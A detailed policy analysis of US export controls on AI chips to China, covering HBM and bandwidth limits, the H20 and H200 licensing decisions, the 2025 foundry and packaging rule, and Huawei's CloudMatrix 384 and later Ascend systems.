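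In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but American controls on memory sales could not cut it off, because the HBM would be made in China.

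## Bandwidth limits on finished chips: the H20 and H200 decisions

The December 2024 ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still let Nvidia sell China fast memory if it was inside a slow enough chip. In April 2025 the United States stopped this by requiring licences for chips based on their memory bandwidth. It later allowed sales again, first of Nvidia's H20 and then of the much stronger H200. By December 2026, ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy the H200, but the Chinese government had let in only a small share of the chips on offer.

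### A slow processor with fast memory

Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023, after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had brought the A800 and H800 under control. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a modified H100 with fewer processing cores, optimised for inference and memory bandwidth. The commonly reported specifications are 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. If its logic die is the same size as the H100's, its scores under the 2023 rule are:

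TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before selling China a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. The H20 was just under both figures.

The H20 therefore had about 15% of the H100's processing speed but 19% more memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters far more when serving a single user of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights. The H20 can read the weights for one token in 17.5 milliseconds (70 gigabytes ÷ 4 terabytes per second), while the H100 needs about 21. The arithmetic for that token takes the H20 only about 1 millisecond, so its slower processor doesn't delay the output.

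The advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once. With about 18 simultaneous users, the H20 takes as long to do the arithmetic as to read the weights, while the H100 reaches that point at about 150. Adding more users beyond that point doesn't raise a chip's total output, which is limited to about 1,060 tokens per second on the H20 and about 7,000 on the H100. The gap is narrower for long conversations, which depend more on memory bandwidth. The H20 is also much slower at prefill. It would take at least 9.5 seconds to process a prompt of 10,000 tokens, compared with 1.4 seconds for an H100, and would be similarly slow at most of the work in training.

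### The April 2025 licence requirement

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. BIS made this change in letters to chipmakers, not in a published rule. Press reports at the time said that a chip needed a licence if it had at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s of the two combined. These figures are less certain than those in BIS's published rules.

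If they are right, the H20 had almost three times the permitted memory bandwidth. A chip just under the limit would need 50 milliseconds to read the 70-gigabyte model, so it could give a single user no more than 20 tokens per second. The letters also brought back a limit on link speed, about a year and a half after BIS dropped the first one. This time a chip needed a licence if it exceeded any one of the limits, so Nvidia couldn't avoid the licence requirement by slowing only the links.

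Nvidia again designed products to stay within the bandwidth limits. The Congressional Research Service reports that Nvidia planned a chip called the B30 with GDDR7, a type of graphics memory, instead of HBM. According to press reports, another of its chips for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second.

The US government reversed course that summer, and in August 2025 BIS approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip, the MI308, on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out two possible legal problems. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a separate law bars BIS from charging fees for export licences. China then raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D.

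### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, and its only advantage is more and faster memory, the component that the United States was trying to keep from Huawei.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Sellers still needed a licence, but BIS would judge applications case by case instead of presumptively denying them, provided the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table compares these limits with the chips' specifications, using figures from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* for the H200 and MI325X. The last two columns apply to a single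 user of the 70-gigabyte model.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Time to read the model | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 17.5 ms | 57 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3.35 | 21 ms | 48 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | 14.6 ms | 69 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6.0 | 11.7 ms | 86 |
| January 2026 limit | 21,000 | 6.5 | 10.8 ms | 93 |

The MI325X has 99% of the permitted TPP and 92% of the permitted bandwidth, so BIS appears to have set the limits just above that chip's specifications. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits.

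BIS defined the bandwidth limit more carefully than the 2022 limit on chip-to-chip speed. A chip must stay below both limits to qualify, whereas in 2022 Nvidia could avoid controls on a chip by lowering either specification. The total includes all the DRAM a chip uses, whether HBM in the package or graphics memory outside it, so a designer can't get around the limit by changing the type of memory. Memory that the chip reaches over its links to other chips must count towards either the memory total or the interconnect total. BIS set no limit on the interconnect, but sellers must report its speed.

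BIS also now requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment and confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect speed, rather than relying on the manufacturer's published specifications. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the testing must take place in the United States and the new policy covers only exports from there. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips into the country before sending them to China, which let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff. The tariff avoids an explicit charge on exports, which was the weak point of the H20 deal.

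Other conditions are closer to monitoring than denial. The seller must describe the buyer's physical security and list any customers in China or seven other countries who will use the chips remotely. Buyers that rent out the chips must agree to get permission from BIS before passing on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users.

The BIS remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips that the seller knows will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule does not use memory bandwidth, so the threshold is about 760 chips for both the H100 and the H200, even though the H200 has 43% more bandwidth.

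### The condition on American supply

The January rule also required sellers to show that American customers would not face shortages. Measured by TPP, total exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States. The seller also had to certify that the exports would not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, and would not divert factory capacity from making similar or better chips for American users.

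That condition mentions only "global foundry capacity", not memory. But the first part of the certification covers delays from any cause. If Nvidia put scarce HBM into H200s for China and had to postpone an American order for Blackwells, it would violate that part even if TSMC had capacity to spare.

As the rule took effect, John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about the DRAM shortage. He called it an "immediate challenge" under the new conditions and expected it to limit the number of licences BIS could grant, according to Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

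BIS gave no method for deciding whether a sale would cause a delay. In March, the Institute for Progress proposed one in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), which treats chips already in stock differently from chips that Nvidia would have to make.

Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and American demand for new ones looked weak. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But the price of renting an H200 in the cloud rose during 2025 from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour, and Chinese buyers were reportedly paying $27,000 per chip when online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling the stock to China would deprive American customers. However, it would count a sale as a diversion if even one American customer wanted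 the chip at the Chinese price, and only Nvidia and its customers have the information to determine whether any did.

For newly made H200s, IFP found strong evidence of diversion. Suppliers of logic dies, HBM and advanced packaging had all sold out much or all of their capacity for 2026. Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. The H200 also uses the same eight-layer HBM3E stacks as the B200, a Blackwell chip, so Nvidia could move them from one product to the other without asking its suppliers to change anything. An H200 has six stacks and a B200 has eight. If the supply of those stacks is fixed:

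100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s delayed

A B200 has nearly 2.3 times the processing speed of an H200, so IFP calculates that the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China would gain.

That ratio depends on which part runs out first and on what the comparison measures. A B200 has about 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so the American loss of bandwidth would be only 1.25 times China's gain. If logic dies were scarcer than memory, 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s, because each B200 has two large dies. The American loss of computing power would then still be about 1.1 times China's gain.

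Nvidia's decisions support the claim that the chips compete for capacity. By early March it had made about 250,000 H200s for China. It stopped production while it waited for Chinese import approval, and reportedly moved the capacity to Vera Rubin chips for American customers. The 250,000 finished chips also show a weakness in the condition. A company that makes chips before it applies for a licence can present them as surplus stock, and by then BIS can no longer prevent the diversion of capacity.

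Despite the shortage, BIS had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports a limit of 100,000 chips per company, or 1 million in all. The total is at the top of IFP's estimate of what the 50% rule would allow, and only slightly more than the 950,000 chips Nvidia would have had in stock if it had sold none. BIS may therefore have accepted that the existing stock could fill most of the orders, but it has not published its reasoning.

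### What reached China

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in August. Most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that Hong Kong, where most of the chips were to remain, can't supply the power to run them.

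China's government was the main obstacle to H200 imports. In July officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. By early November about 600,000 were stored in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

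Nvidia's accounts suggest far fewer sales. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips, while 600,000 would have cost $16 billion. Nvidia or its partners may still have owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the anonymous estimate may be too high.

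On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Kress didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The US licensing policy had not changed.

### Did H200 sales keep buyers away from Huawei?

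Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese companies would not buy inferior domestic chips if they could get American ones. They said Huawei would then earn less to spend on improving its products, and Chinese developers would keep using Nvidia's software. Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in a podcast quoted by Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

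They were right about what Chinese companies wanted. IFP reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January. At the end of October, unofficial sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is 750,000 yuan (about $110,000) per chip, including a share of the server's other parts. Huawei was quoting a third as much for its Ascend 950DT card, whose memory is only slightly slower at 4 terabytes per second. H200 buyers were probably paying mainly for its faster processor and Nvidia's software.

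But the Chinese government made the decision, and it chose to protect demand for Chinese chips, Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200, as Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

Even unrestricted imports might have done little to Huawei's sales in 2026. Huawei was short of memory and could raise its prices sharply, so it was probably selling almost every chip it could make. An imported H200 would then add to China's computing power rather than replace an Ascend. Competition could still have forced Huawei to lower its prices. The argument for selling will become stronger if Chinese factories make enough HBM for Huawei to expand. AI Frontiers argues that the sales can counter Huawei only if the HBM controls stay strict.

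### Did the sales hand over the bandwidth that the ban withholds?

Opponents argued that every H200 gives China memory that Samsung and SK Hynix cannot legally sell to Huawei. IFP estimated that 1 million H200s would provide about four times as much computing power as all the AI chips China could make in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as 1 million H200s would provide.

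The comparison is worse for the HBM ban when it uses memory bandwidth. If Huawei makes the mix of chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026, their combined bandwidth will be about 3.9 million terabytes per second. The H200s would have added:

1 million licensed chips × 4.8 = 4.8 million terabytes per second

89,000 chips, from Nvidia's quarterly sales × 4.8 ≈ 0.4 million terabytes per second

The licences could have more than doubled the memory bandwidth that China gained from Huawei that year, but the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter amount to about 11% of Huawei's total. The opponents' warning was reasonable given what the United States had approved. Most of what they warned about didn't happen because China restricted imports, but it still could if China chose to lift the restrictions and Nvidia resumed shipments.

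H200s are at least a poor source of memory stacks to remove and reuse in Huawei's own chips. Each H200 costs $27,000, and its six stacks would be worth about $24,000 at the price a Shenzhen broker quoted in November, even if all six survived removal.

Weaker chips could supply more total bandwidth than the H200. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If the reported limit of April 2025 still applies, each card has less than 1.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Three million cards could then have up to 4.2 million terabytes per second in total, more than Huawei's entire output for the year. A limit on each chip can't prevent a buyer from ordering more chips, but it can make them less useful for large models,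 which an operator would have to split across several cards connected by slower links.

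## Chip packaging and the January 2025 foundry rule

An AI chip's logic dies and memory first come together at the packaging plant. Before that, a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) may know only that a customer has ordered a large die, and a memory maker knows only that someone has bought HBM. In January 2025 the United States began to rely on what packagers can see, after Huawei obtained millions of dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC through an intermediary.

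### How a package comes together

TSMC calls its packaging process CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of the steps. TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers, with copper wiring on top and vertical connections down into the silicon. It tests the logic dies, discards the faulty ones and places the rest on the interposers with HBM stacks beside them. Thousands of tiny solder bumps under each part melt when heated and join it to the wiring. TSMC then fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer to expose the vertical connections and cuts the wafer into modules. Finally, it mounts each module on a substrate, a small board that connects the chip to the rest of the server.

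During packaging, a part can be placed slightly out of line, or a bump can fail to join. Silicon and substrate also expand by different amounts when heated, which can bend or crack a module. Testing the dies beforehand doesn't prevent any of this. Because the resin holds everything in place, a packager can rarely replace one bad part, so a single failure usually wastes the good parts too.

Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. If each of these ten parts had a 98% chance of surviving assembly, the share of working chips would be:

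0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

With twenty parts it would be 67%. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work, which would mean Huawei had lost about 1.5 million memory stacks to failed packages by the end of 2025, enough for 190,000 more 910Cs.

### Who packages AI chips

Almost all leading American AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google and Amazon, depend on TSMC's CoWoS packaging, according to IFP. Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output. That output is therefore at most about 1.7 million wafers for the year, or 140,000 a month. Late in 2025, TSMC reportedly could not give Google all the packaging capacity it wanted.

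Larger packages use up that capacity faster. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans to go from packages 5.5 times the size of the largest possible die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so the most it could hold is:

2026: 70,700 ÷ (5.5 × 850) ≈ 15 packages

2028: 70,700 ÷ (14 × 850) ≈ 6 packages

The real numbers are lower, because rectangles don't fill a circle.

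ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States, Intel, Samsung and Chinese companies also do advanced packaging. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025. Foreign packagers can't legally serve Huawei, so Chinese plants presumably assembled nearly all of those chips. How well these plants perform is uncertain.

Huawei will need more from its packagers over the next two years. It plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, so the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be four times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects the manufacturing process to contribute little, because SMIC's next one will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. The rest has to come from more silicon:

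4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as much

The 950 has about 800 square millimetres of logic dies, so the 970 would need roughly 2,700, which is more than three dies of the largest possible size. A better circuit design could reduce that figure, but Epoch AI still calls Huawei's plan "largely a packaging roadmap". If Chinese packagers can't assemble such large chips reliably, Huawei will lose scarce memory each time a package fails.

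### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. The orders came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, in 2023 and 2024. The older Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two, so the dies were enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs before any packaging losses. Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM was enough for about 1.6 million. Huawei had bought the dies and the memory separately, and Chinese plants could package them together.

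Patel and colleagues believe that without TSMC's dies, Huawei would have made far fewer chips in 2024 and 2025, when SMIC was still struggling to increase production. In September 2025, they expected Huawei's supply of these dies to run out within nine months.

TSMC has said it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 and contacted the US Commerce Department when the problem became known in October 2024. It also stopped shipments to Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion, but none appears to have been announced since. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that fines for export violations are rising in general, while the government has cut back on training companies to comply.

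TSMC plausibly didn't know, although orders for millions of very large dies should have prompted questions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that foundries have trouble judging what they are making. Contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and the file is a poor guide to performance. If the customer has the dies packaged elsewhere, the foundry never sees the finished product.

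Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. By 2025 it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and pay another company to package it into a more powerful product.

### How the rule works

The January 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. It applies to any logic die made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packager wants to export such a die, BIS presumes that it is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The company then needs whatever licence an AI chip would need, unless it can overcome the presumption. The customer's word alone is no longer enough. The original rule accepted four kinds of assurance:

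| Who vouches for the chip | Conditions |
|---|---|
| An approved designer | BIS has vetted the company and put it on a list |
| An authorised designer | The company has its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed friendly country and no parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and the foundry reports its purchases to BIS |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and attests that the chip is under the transistor limit |
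| An approved packager | It attests that the chip is under the transistor limit |

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and none from mainland China. The list of approved packagers had 24, including TSMC, Samsung, ASE and Amkor. Until November 2026, a Chinese designer that wanted an advanced die without a licence had to use one of the last two routes.

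The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package, and until 2027 it is the same with or without HBM. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, so that ordinary chips can grow more complex without needing a licence.

Checking the limit requires no access to the design. The packager multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the dies. Suppose a customer orders 200-square-millimetre dies on a process that fits 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, as SMIC's best one does:

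One die: 200 × 113 million ≈ 23 billion transistors

Two dies in one package: 2 × 23 billion ≈ 45 billion transistors

The foundry could not tell from a die well under the limit that the packaged chip would be well over it, so BIS wants the attestation from whoever assembles the final package. It accepts attestations only from companies it has vetted, because a packager working with a smuggler could lie.

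The rule would have covered the Sophgo order. Each logic die in the 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, so it exceeds the transistor limit on any process that fits more than 45 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about twice that many. Sophgo also could not have vouched for the die, because it is a Chinese company.

The rule is weaker against smaller AI chips. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. A chip with 30 billion transistors that used them equally well would have a TPP of:

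15,800 × 30 ÷ 80 ≈ 5,900

That is above the 4,800 at which a data-centre chip needs a licence for China. Such a chip would still legally need a licence, because the attestation only removes the presumption, but the foundry would again be relying on the customer's description. BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit is an advanced AI chip. That is reasonable for most phone and car chips, but less so for a chip designed to fit under the limit.

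Decoy packages, in which smugglers attach restricted memory to a useless processor, also pass the transistor test. Their processors have few transistors, so a packager could truthfully attest that the package is under the limit. SPIL, which assembled the decoys that SemiAnalysis described in 2025, belongs to ASE, one of the approved packagers. A packager can see that expensive memory is being paired with a weak processor, but the rule doesn't address this.

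### Whether the rule is in force

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. BIS also added 16 organisations in China and Singapore, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. It was then unclear for a year and a half whether a foundry could legally send bare dies to an unapproved designer outside China without making the checks, because the rule's worldwide licence requirement came from a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that measure.

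BIS never withdrew the foundry rule. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the main deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer in a friendly country will count as authorised only for 180 days after it applies for approval. In June, two senators urged the government to stop foundries from making AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

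The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 settled much of this, though BIS (2026) didn't mention foundries when announcing it. Morrison Foerster reports that it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption about advanced dies and narrows the ways to overcome it. The restrictions depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

For the Chinese designers affected, technical checks by TSMC no longer overcome the presumption. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) cites two people who said TSMC had ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until then. The affected customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips that have no HBM and need no advanced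 packaging. TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders placed through overseas subsidiaries.

A stricter version of the original rule is in force, and the largest foundry is acting on it. There is less evidence of how well the rule worked before November. In September 2025, eight months after it took effect, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting server processors made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process by ordering through shell companies. They considered the existing customer checks insufficient. No company appears to have been publicly fined for breaking the rule.

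The stricter version also affects more companies that the rule isn't aimed at. Carmakers and electronics companies still use many 14- and 16-nanometre chips. According to InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report, TSMC has also delayed orders from some designers outside China while it checks them, and having few transistors or no HBM no longer guarantees an exemption. Lee Hyung-doo (이형두), writing in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, expects the change to hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers, which used the approved-packager route to process orders quickly.

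### Controls on packaging tools

None of these checks applies to chips that Chinese companies make and package themselves. To slow that work, the United States would have to restrict the machines used for it, and its controls on packaging tools mainly cover those for stacking memory. The controls may also cover some machines for making interposers, because interposers have vertical connections like those in HBM. But an interposer's wiring is coarse enough to print with lithography machines several generations old, which Chinese factories already have.

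The January 2025 rule did tighten one related control by broadening the definition of advanced DRAM, whose makers face strict limits on American supplies. BIS had revised that definition a month earlier, but then found that its numbers came from a theoretical industry roadmap that didn't match what factories produced. The new definition covers memory cells smaller than 0.0026 square microns instead of 0.0019, and densities above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre instead of 0.288. It also covers any DRAM die with more than 3,000 vertical connections, a feature typical of HBM. The change extended the limits to memory factories that the December definition had missed.

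The controls leave out hybrid bonders. Even a machine they do restrict could reach China through a third country, according to Patel and colleagues, because Japan and the Netherlands have no equivalent of the American controls on re-exports.

### Denying chips or counting them

Refusing to package Huawei's chips abroad would accomplish little, because Huawei doesn't depend on foreign packagers. The January rule can deny China AI chips mainly by controlling where TSMC's dies go. If a foundry sends advanced dies only to packagers it trusts, it is much harder for anyone to build up another stock of loose dies. This control matters less as Huawei moves to dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT. The best remaining option is to deny Huawei the tools for very large packages, which it needs by 2028, though nobody has shown that those tools are as hard to replace as lithography machines.

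Packaging is a better place to count chips because a few plants assemble nearly all the AI chips made outside China, and an inspector could compare their output with records from other companies. Each H200 contains one logic die and six HBM stacks, so a plant that finished 100,000 of them should have received 100,000 dies from the foundry and 600,000 stacks from the memory makers, plus the parts lost in failed packages.

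A packager could cheat most easily by overstating its packaging losses. If it got 90 working chips out of every 100, it could report 80 and secretly sell the other ten, or one in nine of its working chips. An inspector would need to examine the scrap, or at least compare the reported losses with those of similar plants. BIS already requires a simpler count of stacks under its exception for older HBM.

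The January rule requires foundries to send BIS quarterly reports listing each authorised designer's name, the products it bought and the quantity of each. But foundries don't have to report sales to approved designers, so the reports leave out Nvidia, AMD and Google, which account for most of the world's AI chips. Including sales to those companies would require little new work from the foundries and would let the US government count the AI chips made outside China.

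Even a packager that counted every chip wouldn't know which data centre each one would end up in or what its owner would train on it. It could, however, record each chip's serial number, which inspectors could later look for in data centres.

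## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and the market for network parts

Controls on memory and chipmaking machines have left Huawei with fewer and much weaker AI chips than Nvidia has. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, which makes network equipment a possible target for further controls. Such controls would be least likely to work against CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei began delivering in March 2025, because Huawei designed most of the system's network itself.

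### 384 chips in one fast network

The scale-up network in Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in a single rack. CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Huawei's own account, describe how. Twelve of the racks hold 48 servers, each with eight Ascends, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. The other four racks hold a second tier of switch chips, which connects the servers to one another:

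(48 servers × 7) + 112 second-tier chips = 448 switch chips

The system therefore has more switch chips than AI chips. The second tier has enough capacity for every server to send data at full speed at once. Zuo and colleagues report that sending data between servers, rather than within one, reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

Fast copper links are too short to span 16 racks, so Huawei uses optical transceivers, small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 of them, or 18 for every Ascend, each carrying 400 gigabits per second. Most are for the scale-up network, where the NVL72 uses copper.

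Most fast transceivers contain a digital signal processor (DSP), a chip that cleans up the signal. Huawei chose a type called linear pluggable optics, which has no DSP and relies on the chips at either end of the link to do that work. This saves power and avoids the need for a part that comes mainly from two American companies.

### More links and more electricity

Patel and colleagues compare CloudMatrix 384 with the Blackwell version of the NVL72:

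| | CloudMatrix 384 relative to NVL72 | Power per unit, relative to NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3 times | 0.8 times |
| Computing power (16-bit) | Almost double | 2.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times | 1.9 times |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Total power | 4.1 times | |

Each Ascend has about a third of a Blackwell chip's computing power, but CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's Blackwell system, so it is faster overall. It also uses more electricity. Patel and colleagues think China can supply the extra power, because since about 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. Nvidia faced the same tradeoff in 2022, when it announced a 256-chip system with optical links. It never put the system into production because the many transceivers made it too expensive and unreliable and used too much power.

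Better links help Huawei use its chips well, but they do not increase its supply of chips or relieve its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A CloudMatrix 384 contains 3,072 HBM stacks, more than five times the 576 in an NVL72, but provides less than twice the computing power.

How well the CloudMatrix 384 performs depends on the job. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek's R1 model with one expert on each of 320 logic dies and generated 1,943 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 on Nvidia's H800, which has about 30% more 8-bit computing power than Huawei's chip. The comparison somewhat favors Huawei, which ran a controlled test, while DeepSeek was serving real customers. Still, the result is decent evidence that the system works for inference.

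The evidence on training is less favorable to Huawei. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI attributes the trouble to Huawei's immature software, which a fast network does not fix.

### Larger systems since 2025

Xu (2025), a speech by one of Huawei's chairmen titled *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, says the company had deployed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the total had passed 1,000 a year later. If all of them were full-sized, they would contain about 6.9 million fast transceivers. Cignal AI (2026) counts just over 42 million modules of that speed or faster shipped worldwide in 2025. Huawei may have faced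 other constraints, but a lack of optical modules has not held it back.

The larger systems are at different stages. In the table, link speeds are Epoch AI's figures for one direction:

| System | Chips in the scale-up network | Link speed per chip | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Over 1,000 deployed |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | Up to 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | In commercial use, sizes unclear |
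| Huawei Ascend 960 system | Up to 4,096 | Unclear | Announced, first chips due in early 2027 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | Up to 15,488 | 1.1 TB/s | Announced in 2025 for late 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Vera Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Shipping |

The machine that Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the Atlas 950's advertised maximum of 8,192, as Tao Ran (陶然, 2026) noted in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. Huawei opened a cloud service based on Ascend 950 systems to Chinese customers on 30 September and to foreign ones on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). None of these reports describes a working system of the maximum size. At the price Huawei was quoting for the Ascend 950DT, 8,192 chips would cost about 2 billion yuan, twice the total budget that ServerNews reported in November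 for the first 950DT cluster.

In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, any chip can send data to any other at full speed. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips at once, so it arranges its 8,192 chips in layers, with 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in the full system. Data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. The figure of 1 terabyte per second therefore measures how fast a chip can send data into the network, and gives little idea of how fast the data reaches a distant chip. The July exhibit was the size of one group, so it didn't test the layer that joins all eight.

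The memory shortage limits Huawei's larger plans before networking does. Xu announced a cluster of 64 Atlas 950s for the end of 2026, with more than 520,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 of those chips in all of 2026.

Huawei may also have scaled back the next generation. In 2025 it promised a system with 15,488 Ascend 960s, but the one it presented in September 2026 holds up to 4,096. It could still build the bigger version later.

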